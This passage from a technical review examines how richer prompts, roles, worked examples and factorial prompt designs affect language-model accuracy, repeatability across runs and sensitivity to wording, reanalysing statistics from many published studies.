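| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 0.824 | 0.634 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.718 |
| o4 mini | 69.3 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 0.707 | 0.699 | 0.766 |
| o3 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 0.706 | 0.675 | 0.807 |
| o4 mini high | 68.9 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 0.701 | 0.743 | 0.744 |
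| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.7 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 0.689 | 0.723 | 0.745 |

The five models with a default kappa above 0.8 all became less repeatable with each of the two richer prompts. Among the five that started near 0.7, kappa rose in eight of ten comparisons. The median barely moved because the two groups changed in opposite directions.

The self-care cases explain much of this. With the default prompt, the five most repeatable models almost always told people to seek professional care, which made their advice consistent but right only 0% to 5.4% of the time on self-care cases. With the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1 went from 0% to 43.8% correct on these cases, so its advice now varied between tries.

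The number of cases that a model got right at least once in ten runs shows the same change. With the default prompt, GPT-4.1 got 30 of 45 cases right at least once and averaged 29 per run, so nearly every case was either always right or always wrong. With the recognition-primed prompt, it got 38 cases right at least once but averaged fewer than 33 per run. Average accuracy and inconsistency rose together because cases moved from never right to sometimes right, as in the calculated example of the 60 hard helpdesk messages.

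Accuracy also fell slightly on some easier cases. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the non-urgent cases fell from 90% to 83.3%. Averaged over all ten models, accuracy with the recognition-primed prompt rose on 18 cases, typically by 18 percentage points, and fell on 13, typically by 5. Twelve of those 13 were non-urgent.

Some results from the same prompts don't fit this account. GPT-5.2 Instant became much less repeatable, and its accuracy fell by a point or two. With o3, the data-frame prompt improved both accuracy and kappa. Both richer prompts also had the models write out an analysis before answering, while the default prompt asked only for the answer. The written analysis may therefore account for some of the accuracy gain in models without built-in reasoning. It also adds many randomly sampled tokens before the answer, which could explain why GPT-5.2 Instant became less consistent without improving.

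*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) gives a starker example, using language models to tune small neural networks for higher accuracy. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-30B left accuracy at its starting level of 79.88% in all ten runs. A detailed prompt raised the average over ten runs to 85.88%, with a standard deviation of 2.42 points. Each of these runs improved on the starting level, by 2.40 to 9.28 points, so the detailed prompt was better even though its results varied more.

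Claude Opus 4.6 did well with either prompt. The detailed prompt raised its average accuracy from 91.13% to 92.15% and its standard deviation from 0.44 to 0.62 points. The gain in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.0195), but with ten runs per prompt, the difference in spread could easily be due to chance.

### Richer prompts that seem to steady the results

In *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants*, Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models a midterm and a final examination for medical students. Each model took each exam five times with each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the question. The other also included a statement that the model was an expert medical educator and instructions to answer concisely and justify its reasoning step by step.

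The researchers measured stability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They report that the richer prompt lowered it by an average of 0.4 percentage points for the two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and barely changed it for the newer ones. These findings do not match the individual run scores, which the researchers also published.

| Model and examination | Mean score: question only | Mean score: richer prompt | Standard deviation: question only | Standard deviation: richer prompt | Coefficient of variation |
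|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, midterm | 59.2 | 69.8 | 0.84 | 1.64 | 1.41% → 2.35% |
| GPT-3.5, final | 55.0 | 60.2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.82% → 0.74% |
| GPT-4, midterm | 81.4 | 84.6 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.40% → 1.35% |
| GPT-4, final | 84.2 | 87.8 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.99% → 0.95% |

The average reduction across these four rows is about 0.06 points, not 0.4. For GPT-3.5, the spread roughly doubled on one exam and halved on the other. With five runs per prompt, two standard deviations differ significantly only if one is more than three times the other, so both changes could be noise. Hsieh and colleagues also report GPT-3.5's midterm coefficient of variation as 3.5%, but its five scores (60, 59, 58, 60 and 59) give 1.4%. Together, these problems make the evidence for a steadying effect weak.

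In the GPT-4 rows, the standard deviation didn't change, but the coefficient of variation fell slightly because the mean rose. A prompt that raises accuracy will therefore look steadier by the coefficient of variation even when its scores vary as much as before.

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* tested whether models can judge if a drug caused a side effect, and it provides some evidence of a real improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its highest accuracy, 80.4%, with a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with self-consistency. The same prompt also produced the highest agreement between repeats of any model and prompt in the study (Fleiss' kappa of 0.915). However, self-consistency usually means generating several answers and keeping the most common one, which would make results more repeatable whatever else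 the prompt contained. The improvement over the base prompt was modest, and the confidence intervals overlapped considerably.

### Role framing on its own

Hsieh and colleagues combined a role with instructions, so their results can't show what the role contributed. Researchers at Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested the role separately, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another, with and without an expert persona. The personas brought no consistent gain in accuracy, and matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Telling the models to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six.

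Models given the wrong expert role sometimes declined a question, citing a lack of expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 tries. A model that declines 10 of 25 tries can have a success rate of at most 0.6 on that question, so the wrong role can add spread on questions that the model would otherwise get right every time.

In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested roles on a more recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The baseline system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." A second prompt used a role sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", and a third used a full professional profile, typically about 2,500 words, with advice on methods, tools and common mistakes. Over nine sets of science questions, average accuracy with the role sentence was within 0.2 points of the baseline. The full profile averaged 0.6 points below the baseline, a difference small enough to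 be chance. Kassis found no benefit despite working for K-Dense, which created the profiles and had an interest in showing that they help.

Kassis also ran 280 of the questions three times. Accuracy was 70.4%, 72.1% and 72.5% with the baseline, and 72.1%, 72.1% and 72.9% with the full profile. The standard deviation was 1.15 points with the baseline and 0.41 with the full profile, so the profile appears to cut the spread by almost two thirds.

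The item-level results show that the profile probably didn't reduce the spread across runs, and that its three scores happened to land close together. The model's result changed at least once in three runs on 11.1% of questions with the baseline and on 10.7% with the profile. On average, two runs disagreed on 7.4% of questions with the baseline and 7.1% with the profile. Half of that disagreement rate estimates the average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model answers a question correctly. If the 280 questions are independent, the expected standard deviation is therefore √(0.037/280), or 1.15 points, for the baseline and 1.13 points for the profile.

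The profile did more harm on a harder task, where the model had to analyse biological data with software tools. Over three runs on 60 problems, the model solved 60.0%, 60.0% and 50.0% with the baseline, and 48.3%, 41.7% and 50.0% with the profile. The average fell by 10 points, and the spread was similar. Much of the drop came from runs that hit a limit on tokens or time, because the system sent the long profile again at every step.

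Unexpectedly, requests with longer prompts failed less often. On the largest set of questions, provider errors caused 27.9% of requests to fail on the first attempt with the baseline, 14.3% with the role sentence and 1.2% with the profile. If a failed request counts as a wrong answer, the baseline got 54.0% right and the profile 71.6%. A long profile for an unrelated profession reduced failures just as much, so expertise doesn't explain the effect, and the cause is unclear. For a company that doesn't retry failed requests, the difference in failure rates would matter far more than the other differences between the prompts.

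### Outlier runs and tied medians

In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) had GPT-5.5 write programs for five difficult tasks. They used nine prompt styles, including a minimal version, a formal specification, a checklist and a challenge to beat other AI systems. They tried to keep the essential facts the same in every style and ran each prompt nine times per task. Each run produced one program for one task, so good and bad results could not average out within a run the way they do in a test of 100 questions.

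On a task called Prisoner Challenge, eight of the nine prompts had the same median score, 65 out of 100, but their means ranged from 57.7 to 75.0. Most of that 17-point gap came from a minority of unusually good or bad runs. The ninth prompt, the competitive one, had a median of 80 and a mean of 79.4, so its lead does not depend on one or two lucky runs. The overall effect of prompt style on this task was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 after correction for testing five tasks).

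On Number Partitioning, a task that measures speed, any program that crashed or gave a wrong answer scored zero. The minimal prompt had the highest median, 91.8, but one of its nine programs scored zero, which lowered its mean to 80.3, in sixth place. Without that program, the mean would have been about 90.

Nine runs are too few to show that the minimal prompt is fast but unreliable. Four of the nine prompts failed once each on this task, for a total of 4 failures in 81 runs. If all nine had the same failure rate, about 5%, each would have a 63% chance of completing nine runs without a failure, and we would expect five or six prompts to do so. Five did, which is about what we would expect if prompt style made no difference to the failure rate.

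On the other speed task, Maximum Clique Size, the programs had to find the largest fully connected group in networks of increasing size. Every prompt produced at least one program that got no further than networks of 87 points and at least one that reached 183 or more. The differences between prompts were tiny by comparison (p = 0.97), so ranking the prompts by one run each would give an almost random order.

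### Number of runs, test size and starting accuracy

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 993 questions about Scrum, a way of organising software teams, running each model five times with each of three prompts. The standard deviations in accuracy across runs were only 0.1 to 0.58 points, at the low end of published results. The largest occurred with the prompt that gave GPT-5 mini its best accuracy.

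| Study | Runs per prompt | Items per run | Accuracy or score with the plainest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | 3 | 70 and 40 | 76% and 48% |
| Kumar | 6 | 29 | no answer key |
| Kopka and Feufel | 10 | 45 | 50% to 71%, depending on the model |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 5 | 100 | 55% to 92%, depending on the model |
| Kassis, repeated questions | 3 | 280 | 72% |
| Alarifi and Alam | 9 | 1 | 24 to 80 points, depending on the task |
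| Vilar and colleagues | 5 | 993 | above 85% |

Test size explains much of the difference in spread between these studies. The least steady prompt in the Scrum study had a standard deviation of 0.58 points on 993 questions, which corresponds to about 2.9 points on 40 questions if items are independent. In the hospital study, results for the role-and-context prompt ranged over about three comments in 40, or 7.5 points, across three runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. That is nearly eight times the Scrum figure before adjustment for test size and about 1.5 times after it.

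None of these experiments has enough runs to detect a moderate change in spread from the run scores alone. An 80% chance of detecting a standard deviation 1.5 times as large requires about 50 runs of each prompt, a number that *Introducing HALC* (2025) did reach. Another approach is to pool the prompts. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), a test on undergraduate thermodynamics, combined three runs of each of 17 prompts and estimated a standard deviation of 5 points for a single run and about 3 for an average of three. These estimates are useful for comparing averages, but pooling assumes that every prompt has the same spread, so it can't show whether richer prompts widen it.

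Starting accuracy matters roughly as the arithmetic predicts. The spread widened most clearly where the plain prompt almost never worked, as with self-care advice from GPT-4.1 and network tuning by Qwen3-30B. Where models already scored around 90%, as the newer ones did on the medical examinations, the richer prompt changed the average and the spread very little. However, a low starting score on a hard task doesn't always lead to more spread. On the Category 2 hospital comments, examples raised kappa from 0.42 to 0.57, and the three runs were closer together than before.

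Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistent a model's answers are across runs, which matters for predicting a prompt's effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 started with similar accuracy on the care-seeking cases, 65.3% and 64.4%, and both improved with the recognition-primed prompt. GPT-4o's answers already varied between runs, and its kappa stayed at 0.71, while GPT-4.1 had answered almost identically each time and its kappa fell from 0.96 to 0.78.

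## Experiments that cross prompt parts in every combination

Richer prompts often differ from the bare prompt in several ways at once, as in the medical-examination and care-seeking experiments, so readers can't tell which addition changed the results. A full factorial design can separate the effects of the additions by testing them in every combination. If each of *k* parts can be present or absent, the design needs 2ᵏ prompts, or 32 for five parts.

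Researchers who use these designs usually report how much of the variation in scores comes from each prompt part, how much from combinations of parts, and how much is left over. Run spread makes up most of the leftover variation in some studies and almost none in others, so the leftover share is not a reliable measure of run spread.

### How a factorial experiment works

Suppose the helpdesk company tests instructions and worked examples, alone and together, with two runs of each prompt.

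| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| Instructions | 77 | 79 | 78 |
| Examples | 74 | 78 | 76 |
| Instructions and examples | 66 | 78 | 72 |

A company that changed one part at a time would test only the first three prompts. It would find that instructions add 8 points and examples add 6, and might expect an average of 84 with both. The actual average is 72, perhaps because one of the examples conflicts with a rule in the instructions. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on whether the other is present.

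To separate the effects, let *A* be +1 if the prompt has instructions and −1 if it doesn't, and let *B* do the same for examples. The four averages then fit the equation

score = 74 + 1·*A* + 0·*B* − 3·*A*·*B* + error.

The 74 is the average of all eight runs. Going from *A* = −1 to *A* = +1 adds 2 points, so instructions help slightly on average. Examples make no difference on average, and the interaction is larger than either effect.

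The same coefficients can be used to divide up the variation across runs. Squaring each one and multiplying by the eight runs gives 8 for instructions, 0 for examples and 72 for the interaction. The squared differences between each run and its own prompt's average add up to 84, which is the residual. The total is 164, of which instructions account for 5%, the interaction for 44% and the residual for 51%.

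If the analyst leaves out the residual and divides only the remaining 80 among the effects, the interaction's share rises from 44% to 90% on the same data. Running each prompt only once is worse because the noise then becomes part of the estimated effects. If 16 prompts were each run once and their scores contained only normally distributed noise, the largest of the 15 possible effects would still appear to explain about 30% of the variance on average.

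### Direct linking of causal maps

Flandre and colleagues took three smaller maps from a 98-factor map of the causes of obesity: one on food and the built environment, one on psychology, and one on physiology. A model received two of the smaller maps and had to join them. The original map served as the answer key. Besides recall, the researchers measured precision, the share of the model's connections that are in the key.

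In direct linking, the simplest of the three procedures, the model proposed links and then checked them in response to a follow-up prompt. The main prompt involved five two-way choices: whether to explain what a map is, whether to show an example of a good answer, whether to show an example of a bad one, and two choices of data format. Six hosted models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, all in use in mid-2025, answered each of the 32 resulting prompts five times for each pair of maps, at minimum temperature.

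Different prompt parts mattered for different models. Examples explained 35% of the variance in GPT-5's recall. For DeepSeek V3.1, the choice between an array and a list explained 24%, and examples explained less.

A variance share doesn't show whether a prompt part raises or lowers a score, so Flandre and colleagues also compared prompts that differed in only one part. Averaged over the models, adding an example raised precision by 0.032 and lowered recall by 0.028, while adding an explanation raised precision by 0.021 and lowered recall by 0.011. Whether an example improves the prompt therefore depends on whether the user cares more about wrong links or missing ones.

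The example's effect was statistically significant in 37 of 54 tests, but this count is probably too high. The tests treat the five repeats of a prompt as separate evidence, and in direct linking the repeats were almost always identical. Counting one result five times makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.2.

The scoring method also limits what we can conclude from these changes. Two factors count as connected if any path joins them, so a few new links can connect nearly all the factors. Depending on the model, the answers connected 472 to 618 pairs of factors on average, out of about 619 possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 0.92, but choosing the same number of pairs at random scored 1.00.

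### Repeats that match too well

The other two procedures have more steps. In word expansion, the model keeps generating related terms until new ones add little, and then proposes links. In the tree procedure, it generates three or five related ideas for each factor in one map and looks for matches in the other map. It can then expand the unmatched ideas once more. Repeated runs behaved very differently in the tree procedure.

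| Five repeats of each prompt | Direct linking | Word expansion | Tree procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested per pair of maps | 32 | 64 | 16 |
| Cases in which recall varied between repeats | 2 of 576 | 1 of 1,152 | 53 of 288 |
| Pairs of repeats with identical links | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Average overlap between the links of two repeats | 0.998 | 0.9996 | 0.077 |

The overlap is the number of links that two repeats share, divided by the number of different links in the two combined.

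Near-perfect agreement is surprising for long lists of links from hosted models, even at the lowest temperature. Caching could explain it only if it affected some requests and not others, because the same models almost never repeated themselves in the tree procedure.

If the repeats were copies, the near-zero residual in direct linking does not measure spread across runs, and the experiment amounts to 32 single runs per pair of maps. The largest of 31 effects would then explain about 18% of the variance on average from noise alone. Examples explain 35% of the variance in GPT-5's recall, which is well above that, so their effect is probably real. Many of the other effects that Flandre and colleagues list explain close to 10% and could be chance.

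### Cascades and rare successes

In the tree procedure, the residual accounted for 54% of the variance in recall for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for DeepSeek V3.1. Flandre and colleagues suggest that small early differences cascade through the later steps. For example, a model might expand "stress" into "poor sleep" in one run and "high workload" in another, and everything that follows from those ideas then differs too. If each idea has a 90% chance of reappearing when its parent is the same, an idea two steps down has an 81% chance and one five steps down has a 59% chance. A lost branch may also be the only one that would have reached the other map.

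This probably happens, but it can't be the main explanation here. Half of the prompts stopped after one round of suggestions, so nothing could cascade between rounds. The average overlap across all prompts was 0.077, so even if the two-round repeats had no links in common, the one-round repeats would have shared only about 15% of theirs. The answers already differed greatly after one round, perhaps because the prompt asked for open-ended ideas.

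The scores varied much less than the answers. In more than 80% of cases, recall was the same in all five runs, nearly always because it was zero in each. When it varied, typically only one of the five runs had nonzero recall.

This pattern explains an alarming figure in the paper. To estimate recall to within 5% of its value, the median varying case for DeepSeek V3.1 would need 7,684 runs. The calculation is

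runs needed = (1.96 × standard deviation / (0.05 × mean))².

When only one of five runs scores above zero, the standard deviation is √5 times the mean, whatever that run scored. Putting √5 into the formula gives exactly 7,684, so the estimate is based on a single successful run, and five more runs could change it greatly.

A large residual share can also occur when very few runs succeed. For the older DeepSeek V3, the residual was 84.28%, and six effects tied at 16.49% when the residual was left out. Both numbers would result if 78 of 80 runs scored zero and the other two, whose prompts differed only in the example, had small positive scores. The large residual may therefore not mean that scores varied widely.

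Leaving out the residual inflates the other shares, as it did in the helpdesk example. Tree depth explained 29% of the variance in GPT-5's recall with the residual included, and 64% without it. For DeepSeek V3.1, leaving out the residual would raise the share for tree depth from about 2% to 49%. A modeller who saw only the 49% might spend days adjusting a setting that has little effect.

The experiment did not test role framing, because every direct-linking prompt began with "You are a helpful assistant who understands Knowledge Maps" and the tree prompts had their own fixed role sentence. The analysis divides up variation in the scores but does not test whether adding an example or an explanation changes how much repeated runs differ.

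### Why residual variance is not the same as run spread

The residual contains everything that the analyst's model leaves out, so treating it as a measure of random token choice can be misleading. Flandre and colleagues showed this in a further experiment, in which they ran two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B, on their own hardware and chose tokens without random draws. In the tree procedure, the residual was still 65% of the variance in recall for Qwen and 79% for Ministral.

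Yet the repeats hardly varied. None of the tree prompts would have needed more than five runs to estimate recall to within 5% with 90% confidence, so the standard deviation between repeats must have been at most 7% of the mean. Nearly all of the residual must therefore come from other sources, probably differences between the pairs of maps and interactions among three or more factors, which the analysis left out. A later test on maps about suicide prevention included the pair of maps as a factor. It explained 74% of the variance for Ministral on one map, and the residual fell to 6%.

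The same problem affects a large study of medical records. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, had 15 models extract facts such as tumour size from pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. They compared six prompting strategies:

- a plain prompt with no examples
- one worked example
- three worked examples
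- worked examples with step-by-step reasoning
- a majority vote over several such answers
- a "prompt graph" that splits the job into smaller linked questions

They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the strategy.

| Reports | Share from strategy | Share from model | Left over (residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, neurodegenerative diseases | 35.0% | 18.6% | 46.5% |
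| Dutch, liver tumours | 30.8% | 23.9% | 45.4% |
| Dutch, soft-tissue tumours | 1.9% | 28.4% | 69.7% |
| Dutch, melanomas | 1.7% | 17.9% | 80.5% |
| English, soft-tissue tumours | 0.7% | 20.8% | 78.6% |
| Dutch, bowel cancer spread to the liver | 0.4% | 36.7% | 62.9% |
| Czech, sarcomas | 0.2% | 21.5% | 78.3% |

The study included 630 experiments, one for each combination of 15 models, six prompting strategies and seven sets of reports. Strategy explained about a third of the variance on two sets and less than 2% on the other five. The residual variance was large on all seven, but with only one score per combination, random variation between runs can't be separated from interactions between model and strategy.

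Without repeat runs, nobody can separate an interaction between model and prompt from noise. Suppose one model scores 70 with a plain prompt and 80 with examples, and another scores 80 and 70. The two models have the same average, and so do the two prompts, so the residual is 100% of the variance. Examples might reliably help one model and harm the other, or all four scores might be noise around 75.

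Interactions seem to matter in the medical data. Among 105 combinations of model and report set, the prompt graph ranked first in 37, the prompt with three examples in 28, and the plain prompt in only 6. No strategy suited most of the models, although some of these first-place rankings were probably due to chance.

Variance shares also depend on what researchers compare. Spaanderman and colleagues included three tiny models, which averaged 0.57 with their best strategies, while the small, medium and large general-purpose models averaged 0.77 or 0.78. Without the tiny models, the choice of model would probably account for a smaller share of the variance and the other factors for larger shares, even if every prompt worked as before.

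### Modelling the spread itself

To find out whether a prompt part changes run spread, an analyst can calculate the variance between runs for each prompt and then treat that variance as the result to explain. In the helpdesk example, the four variances are 2 for the bare prompt, 2 with instructions, 8 with examples and 72 with both. A suitable model is

ln(variance) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃*A*·*B*.

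The logarithm is useful because variances can't be negative and it turns ratios into differences. The typical variance is √(8 × 72) = 24 for the two prompts with examples and √(2 × 2) = 2 for the two without them, so examples multiply the variance by 12. The same calculation gives a factor of 3 for instructions. In the ordinary analysis, examples had no effect on the average score, and the residual of 51% didn't show that one prompt produced most of the variation between runs.

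Two runs per prompt are far too few to trust these numbers, but a larger factorial experiment could give reliable ones. With 32 prompts and five runs of each, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a part that makes the standard deviation 1.5 times as large, if the run scores are roughly normal. The same 160 runs would test all five parts, whereas comparing just two prompts with the same power takes about 100 runs. Results for single items would make the estimates more precise, because the analyst could model the average *p*(1 − *p*) of each prompt.

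This analysis needs repeats that really vary. It would fail on the direct-linking results, where almost every variance is zero.

### A hundred prompts with fifty runs each

*Introducing HALC* has the most suitable data for such an analysis. The researchers wanted a systematic way to write prompts for labelling texts, and first tested whether a model could tell if German reader comments discussed climate change. They varied eight prompt parts, including a role, background information, detailed indicators, reasoning steps and a request to justify the answer. Some parts had three versions, and crossing all the parts gave 864 prompts. Mistral 7B and Mistral NeMo labelled 100 comments once with each prompt. Most prompts scored around 75%.

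The researchers then drew 100 prompts at random from those that had scored at least 70% and ran each 50 times on both models. Prompts with higher average accuracy had lower variance between runs. The pattern was weaker but still visible over the first five runs, with a correlation between average accuracy and variance of about −0.4 for both models. There was no significant correlation for precision or recall.

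The cutoff at 70% makes this pattern likely, because *p*(1 − *p*) falls as *p* rises above 0.5. If every comment had the same success rate, the standard deviation would fall from 4.6 points at 70% accuracy to 3.6 at 85%. Weaker prompts might behave differently. The human coders found climate change in 31 of the 100 comments, so a prompt that always led to the answer "no" would score 69% in every run, just below the cutoff, with no spread.

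Choosing prompts by a single run also makes the pattern more likely. A prompt with a true average of 67% has a 27% chance of scoring at least 70% in one run if its standard deviation is 5 points, but only about a 0.1% chance if its standard deviation is 1 point. Among the weaker prompts, those with more variable scores were therefore more likely to pass the cutoff.

The result is still useful to someone choosing among prompts that already work fairly well, because the more accurate of those prompts also tended to be more repeatable. It doesn't show that richer prompts are steadier, because the researchers compared variance with average accuracy and did not test which prompt parts changed the variance. Their data are public, so someone else could model the variance using the 5,000 runs per language model, although how the prompts were selected would still be a problem.

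They did examine how the parts affected agreement with human labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. Detailed indicators raised alpha by 0.11 on average, and reasoning steps raised it by 0.04. The two roles, a scientist and a chatbot, changed it by about 0.01 in opposite directions, and neither effect was statistically significant. Scoring the same answers against labels the researchers had agreed on among themselves, instead of their trained coders' labels, raised alpha by 0.10, almost as much as detailed indicators, the most effective prompt part.

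Asking for a justification lowered alpha by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, yet 40 of the 41 best prompts asked for one. Nearly all of the best prompts also had detailed indicators, and most had reasoning steps. Justifications seem to help when combined with those parts and hurt otherwise. Someone who tested a justification only on the bare prompt could easily have discarded it.

### Clear rules and borderline texts

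In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders label 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. Their prompt template had seven parts, including a role, definitions, classification rules and step-by-step reasoning. When they varied the prompts, clear classification rules generally improved agreement with the human coders, while the role contributed relatively little.

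On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models also disagreed with each other more about texts that divided the humans. The researchers measured this disagreement for each text as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". This is the formula for item instability, applied to different models instead of repeated runs. The average was 0.075 for texts on which the humans agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered more answers on the texts that divided the humans.

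A rule that determines how the model answers a borderline text might therefore reduce the spread across runs as well as across wordings, by moving the success rate on that text away from 0.5. It would not necessarily raise accuracy, since the rule can also lead the model to the wrong answer.

Nakamura and colleagues tested clearer rules on one task, deciding whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The revised instructions had sharper definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders, again measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the same people labelled the same texts twice. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with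 the clearer but longer instructions.

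## Studies that reword prompts of different detail

A more detailed prompt could be less sensitive to wording, because clear rules can settle borderline cases, or more sensitive, because it has more words that its writer could have chosen differently. Recent studies mostly find that wording matters less once a prompt defines the categories and lists the permitted answers. The clearest exceptions are cases where the less detailed prompt almost never works.

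### Early experiments on formats and altered inputs

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, drew attention to wording spread, the difference in accuracy between prompts that say the same thing. They changed only the format: capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a word such as "Passage", and the numbering of answer options. They compared ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. It remained with larger models, more examples and extra training to follow instructions.

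Each of these prompts already contained an instruction and, in the main comparisons, one or five worked examples, so extra material alone doesn't guarantee a stable result. Most later studies report the standard deviation. If the ten scores are roughly normal, a range of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, used "sensitivity" for something else. They kept the instructions fixed and altered parts of the input, such as the sentence to classify. If a model answers the original input and *n* altered versions, and its most common answer appears *f* times, then

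sensitivity = 1 − *f*/(*n* + 1).

If a helpdesk message and nine altered versions get the answer "billing" seven times and "login" three times, the sensitivity is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

Accuracy and sensitivity had a correlation of −0.88 across six models and several kinds of prompt. Much of this correlation may come from differences between models, because stronger models tend to be both more accurate and less sensitive. The comparison also included prompts that gave away the correct answer, which probably strengthened the correlation. The software drew each answer at random from the most probable tokens, so some of the measured sensitivity was ordinary variation between runs. When it always took the most probable token, the correlation weakened to −0.55.

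Adding step-by-step reasoning to the worked examples was an exception to the general pattern. Averaged over three models, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 72.9% and sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.27. Both changes are small, but they show that a richer prompt can raise accuracy without making answers steadier. Adding background knowledge to commonsense questions had the reverse effect on GPT-3.5, lowering its sensitivity from 0.31 to 0.20 and its accuracy from 80.0% to 74.6%.

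### From an unfinished sentence to an instruction

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) suspected that many reports of prompt sensitivity came from prompts that never stated the task. Their minimal prompts gave the text and an opening for the model to continue, such as a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". Their instruction prompts named the task and the permitted labels. The bare helpdesk prompt is close to their instruction prompts and more detailed than their minimal ones.

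The researchers wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment, classifying news articles by topic, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. They tested a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each of three LLaMA models. The base versions are trained only to continue text, while the instruction-tuned versions are trained further to follow instructions.

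Pecher and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Label scoring picks the permitted label with the highest probability as the next token. In text scoring, the model writes up to 50 tokens, and the answer counts only if it contains exactly one permitted label.

On the exam questions, the results from label scoring strongly support their argument. For the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1, average accuracy rose from 51.2% with minimal prompts to 68.9% with instructions, and the standard deviation across the ten prompts fell from 20.7 points to 0.7. The base version of LLaMA-3.1 and both versions of LLaMA-2 also became more accurate, and their standard deviations fell from 12–15 points to about 2 or less.

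Text scoring on the news task gives a different picture. The table lists average accuracy and the standard deviation across ten prompts.

| Model | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, base | 3.5% ± 6.8 | 50.8% ± 9.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8.6% ± 14.2 | 68.0% ± 5.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, base | 2.6% ± 3.4 | 33.7% ± 4.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 6.7% ± 8.6 | 41.6% ± 11.5 |
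| LLaMA-2 13B, base | 1.0% ± 1.0 | 38.5% ± 8.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, instruction-tuned | 6.6% ± 10.1 | 67.4% ± 10.6 |

Accuracy rose for all six models, and the spread across wordings widened for five of them, though by less than a point for two. Minimal prompts rarely led the models to write a label, so most scores with those prompts were near zero. With instructions, the models could succeed, but some wordings worked much better than others.

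The two versions of LLaMA-3.1 show both halves of this process on film reviews. With instructions, the base version's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 72.7%, and its standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 21.3 points. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy rose from 14.2% to 91.3%, while its standard deviation fell from 15.4 to 1.3 points. The hard helpdesk messages followed the same pattern, but here the variation is between wordings, not between runs.

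To explain the effect, Pecher and colleagues examined the probabilities of the label words. The base version of LLaMA-3.1 gave the four topic labels a combined probability of about 0.06% after a minimal news prompt and about 32% after an instruction prompt. Prompts that gave the labels a higher probability tended to have higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.53 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.34 for LLaMA-2.

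The ranking of the labels still carried a lot of information in the news results, although Pecher and colleagues describe choices between such tiny probabilities as more or less random. Accuracy was 75% for minimal prompts with above-average label probabilities and 66% for the other minimal prompts, when guessing would give 25%. For instruction prompts, the corresponding figures were 66% and 56%. The low label probabilities do explain why the models rarely wrote a label.

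They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the numbers inside one layer of the model. In the middle layers, probes did almost as well with minimal prompts as with instructions. For the two newer models, probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the task internally whatever the prompt, and that the problem arises close to the output.

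The results from the middle layers support this conclusion, although a probe can find information that the model never uses. The decline in the last layers is harder to interpret. A model calculates its token scores from the last layer with a formula about as simple as a probe. With instruction prompts, LLaMA-3.1 used those scores to reach 85% accuracy on film reviews, so a well-fitted probe on the last layer should do about as well. If the decline also occurs with instruction prompts, it may reflect a problem with the probes.

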